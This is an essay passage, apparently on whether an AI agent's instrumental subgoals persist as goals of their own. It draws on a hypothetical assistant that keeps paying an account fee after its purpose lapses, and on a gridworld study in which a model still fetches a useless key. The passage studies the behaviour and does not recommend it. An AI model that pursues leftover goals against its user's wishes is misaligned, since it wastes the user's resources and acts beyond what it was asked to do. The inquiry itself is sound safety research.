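This complicates the test with the chairs. If Priya cancels the wedding and the assistant keeps paying the fee, an observer might conclude that open accounts are among its final goals. The observer could check by reminding the assistant what the account was for. If it then closes the account, it was serving a purpose it had forgotten. If it understands the reminder and keeps paying, the account has become an end in itself, or at least a firm habit. The sailor resembles the second case, because reminding him that he once needed the wages wouldn't change what he wants.

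The line between the two kinds of goal may not be sharp, even in people. A commenter on Soares's argument compared many of her wants to an apple-pie business, which forms when pies are profitable and closes when they aren't, without trying to perpetuate itself. Someone replied that running such a business is only instrumental, and that the desire for money or status behind it would persist. She agreed, but thought that most human wants are in between, because they feel like final goals but also have to be useful. A Go player's liking for elegant moves, for example, helps the player win. If she is right, it may be more useful to ask how long a want lasts after it stops helping than whether it is instrumental or final.

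Arghal and colleagues found something similar in their grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. An agent indifferent to the key would have done so about half the time.

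The key had never served a purpose in those grids, so this isn't quite a subgoal that outlived its usefulness. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from text about games that keys bring progress. If so, it resembles the sailor, who acquired his taste earlier in life, but it could equally resemble the rats. An experimenter could lock the useless key behind a door that needed a second key. A model that merely drifts towards keys would stop at the door. If the model instead fetched the second key to reach the first, it would be solving a problem that nobody had set it, to get a key it had no use for.
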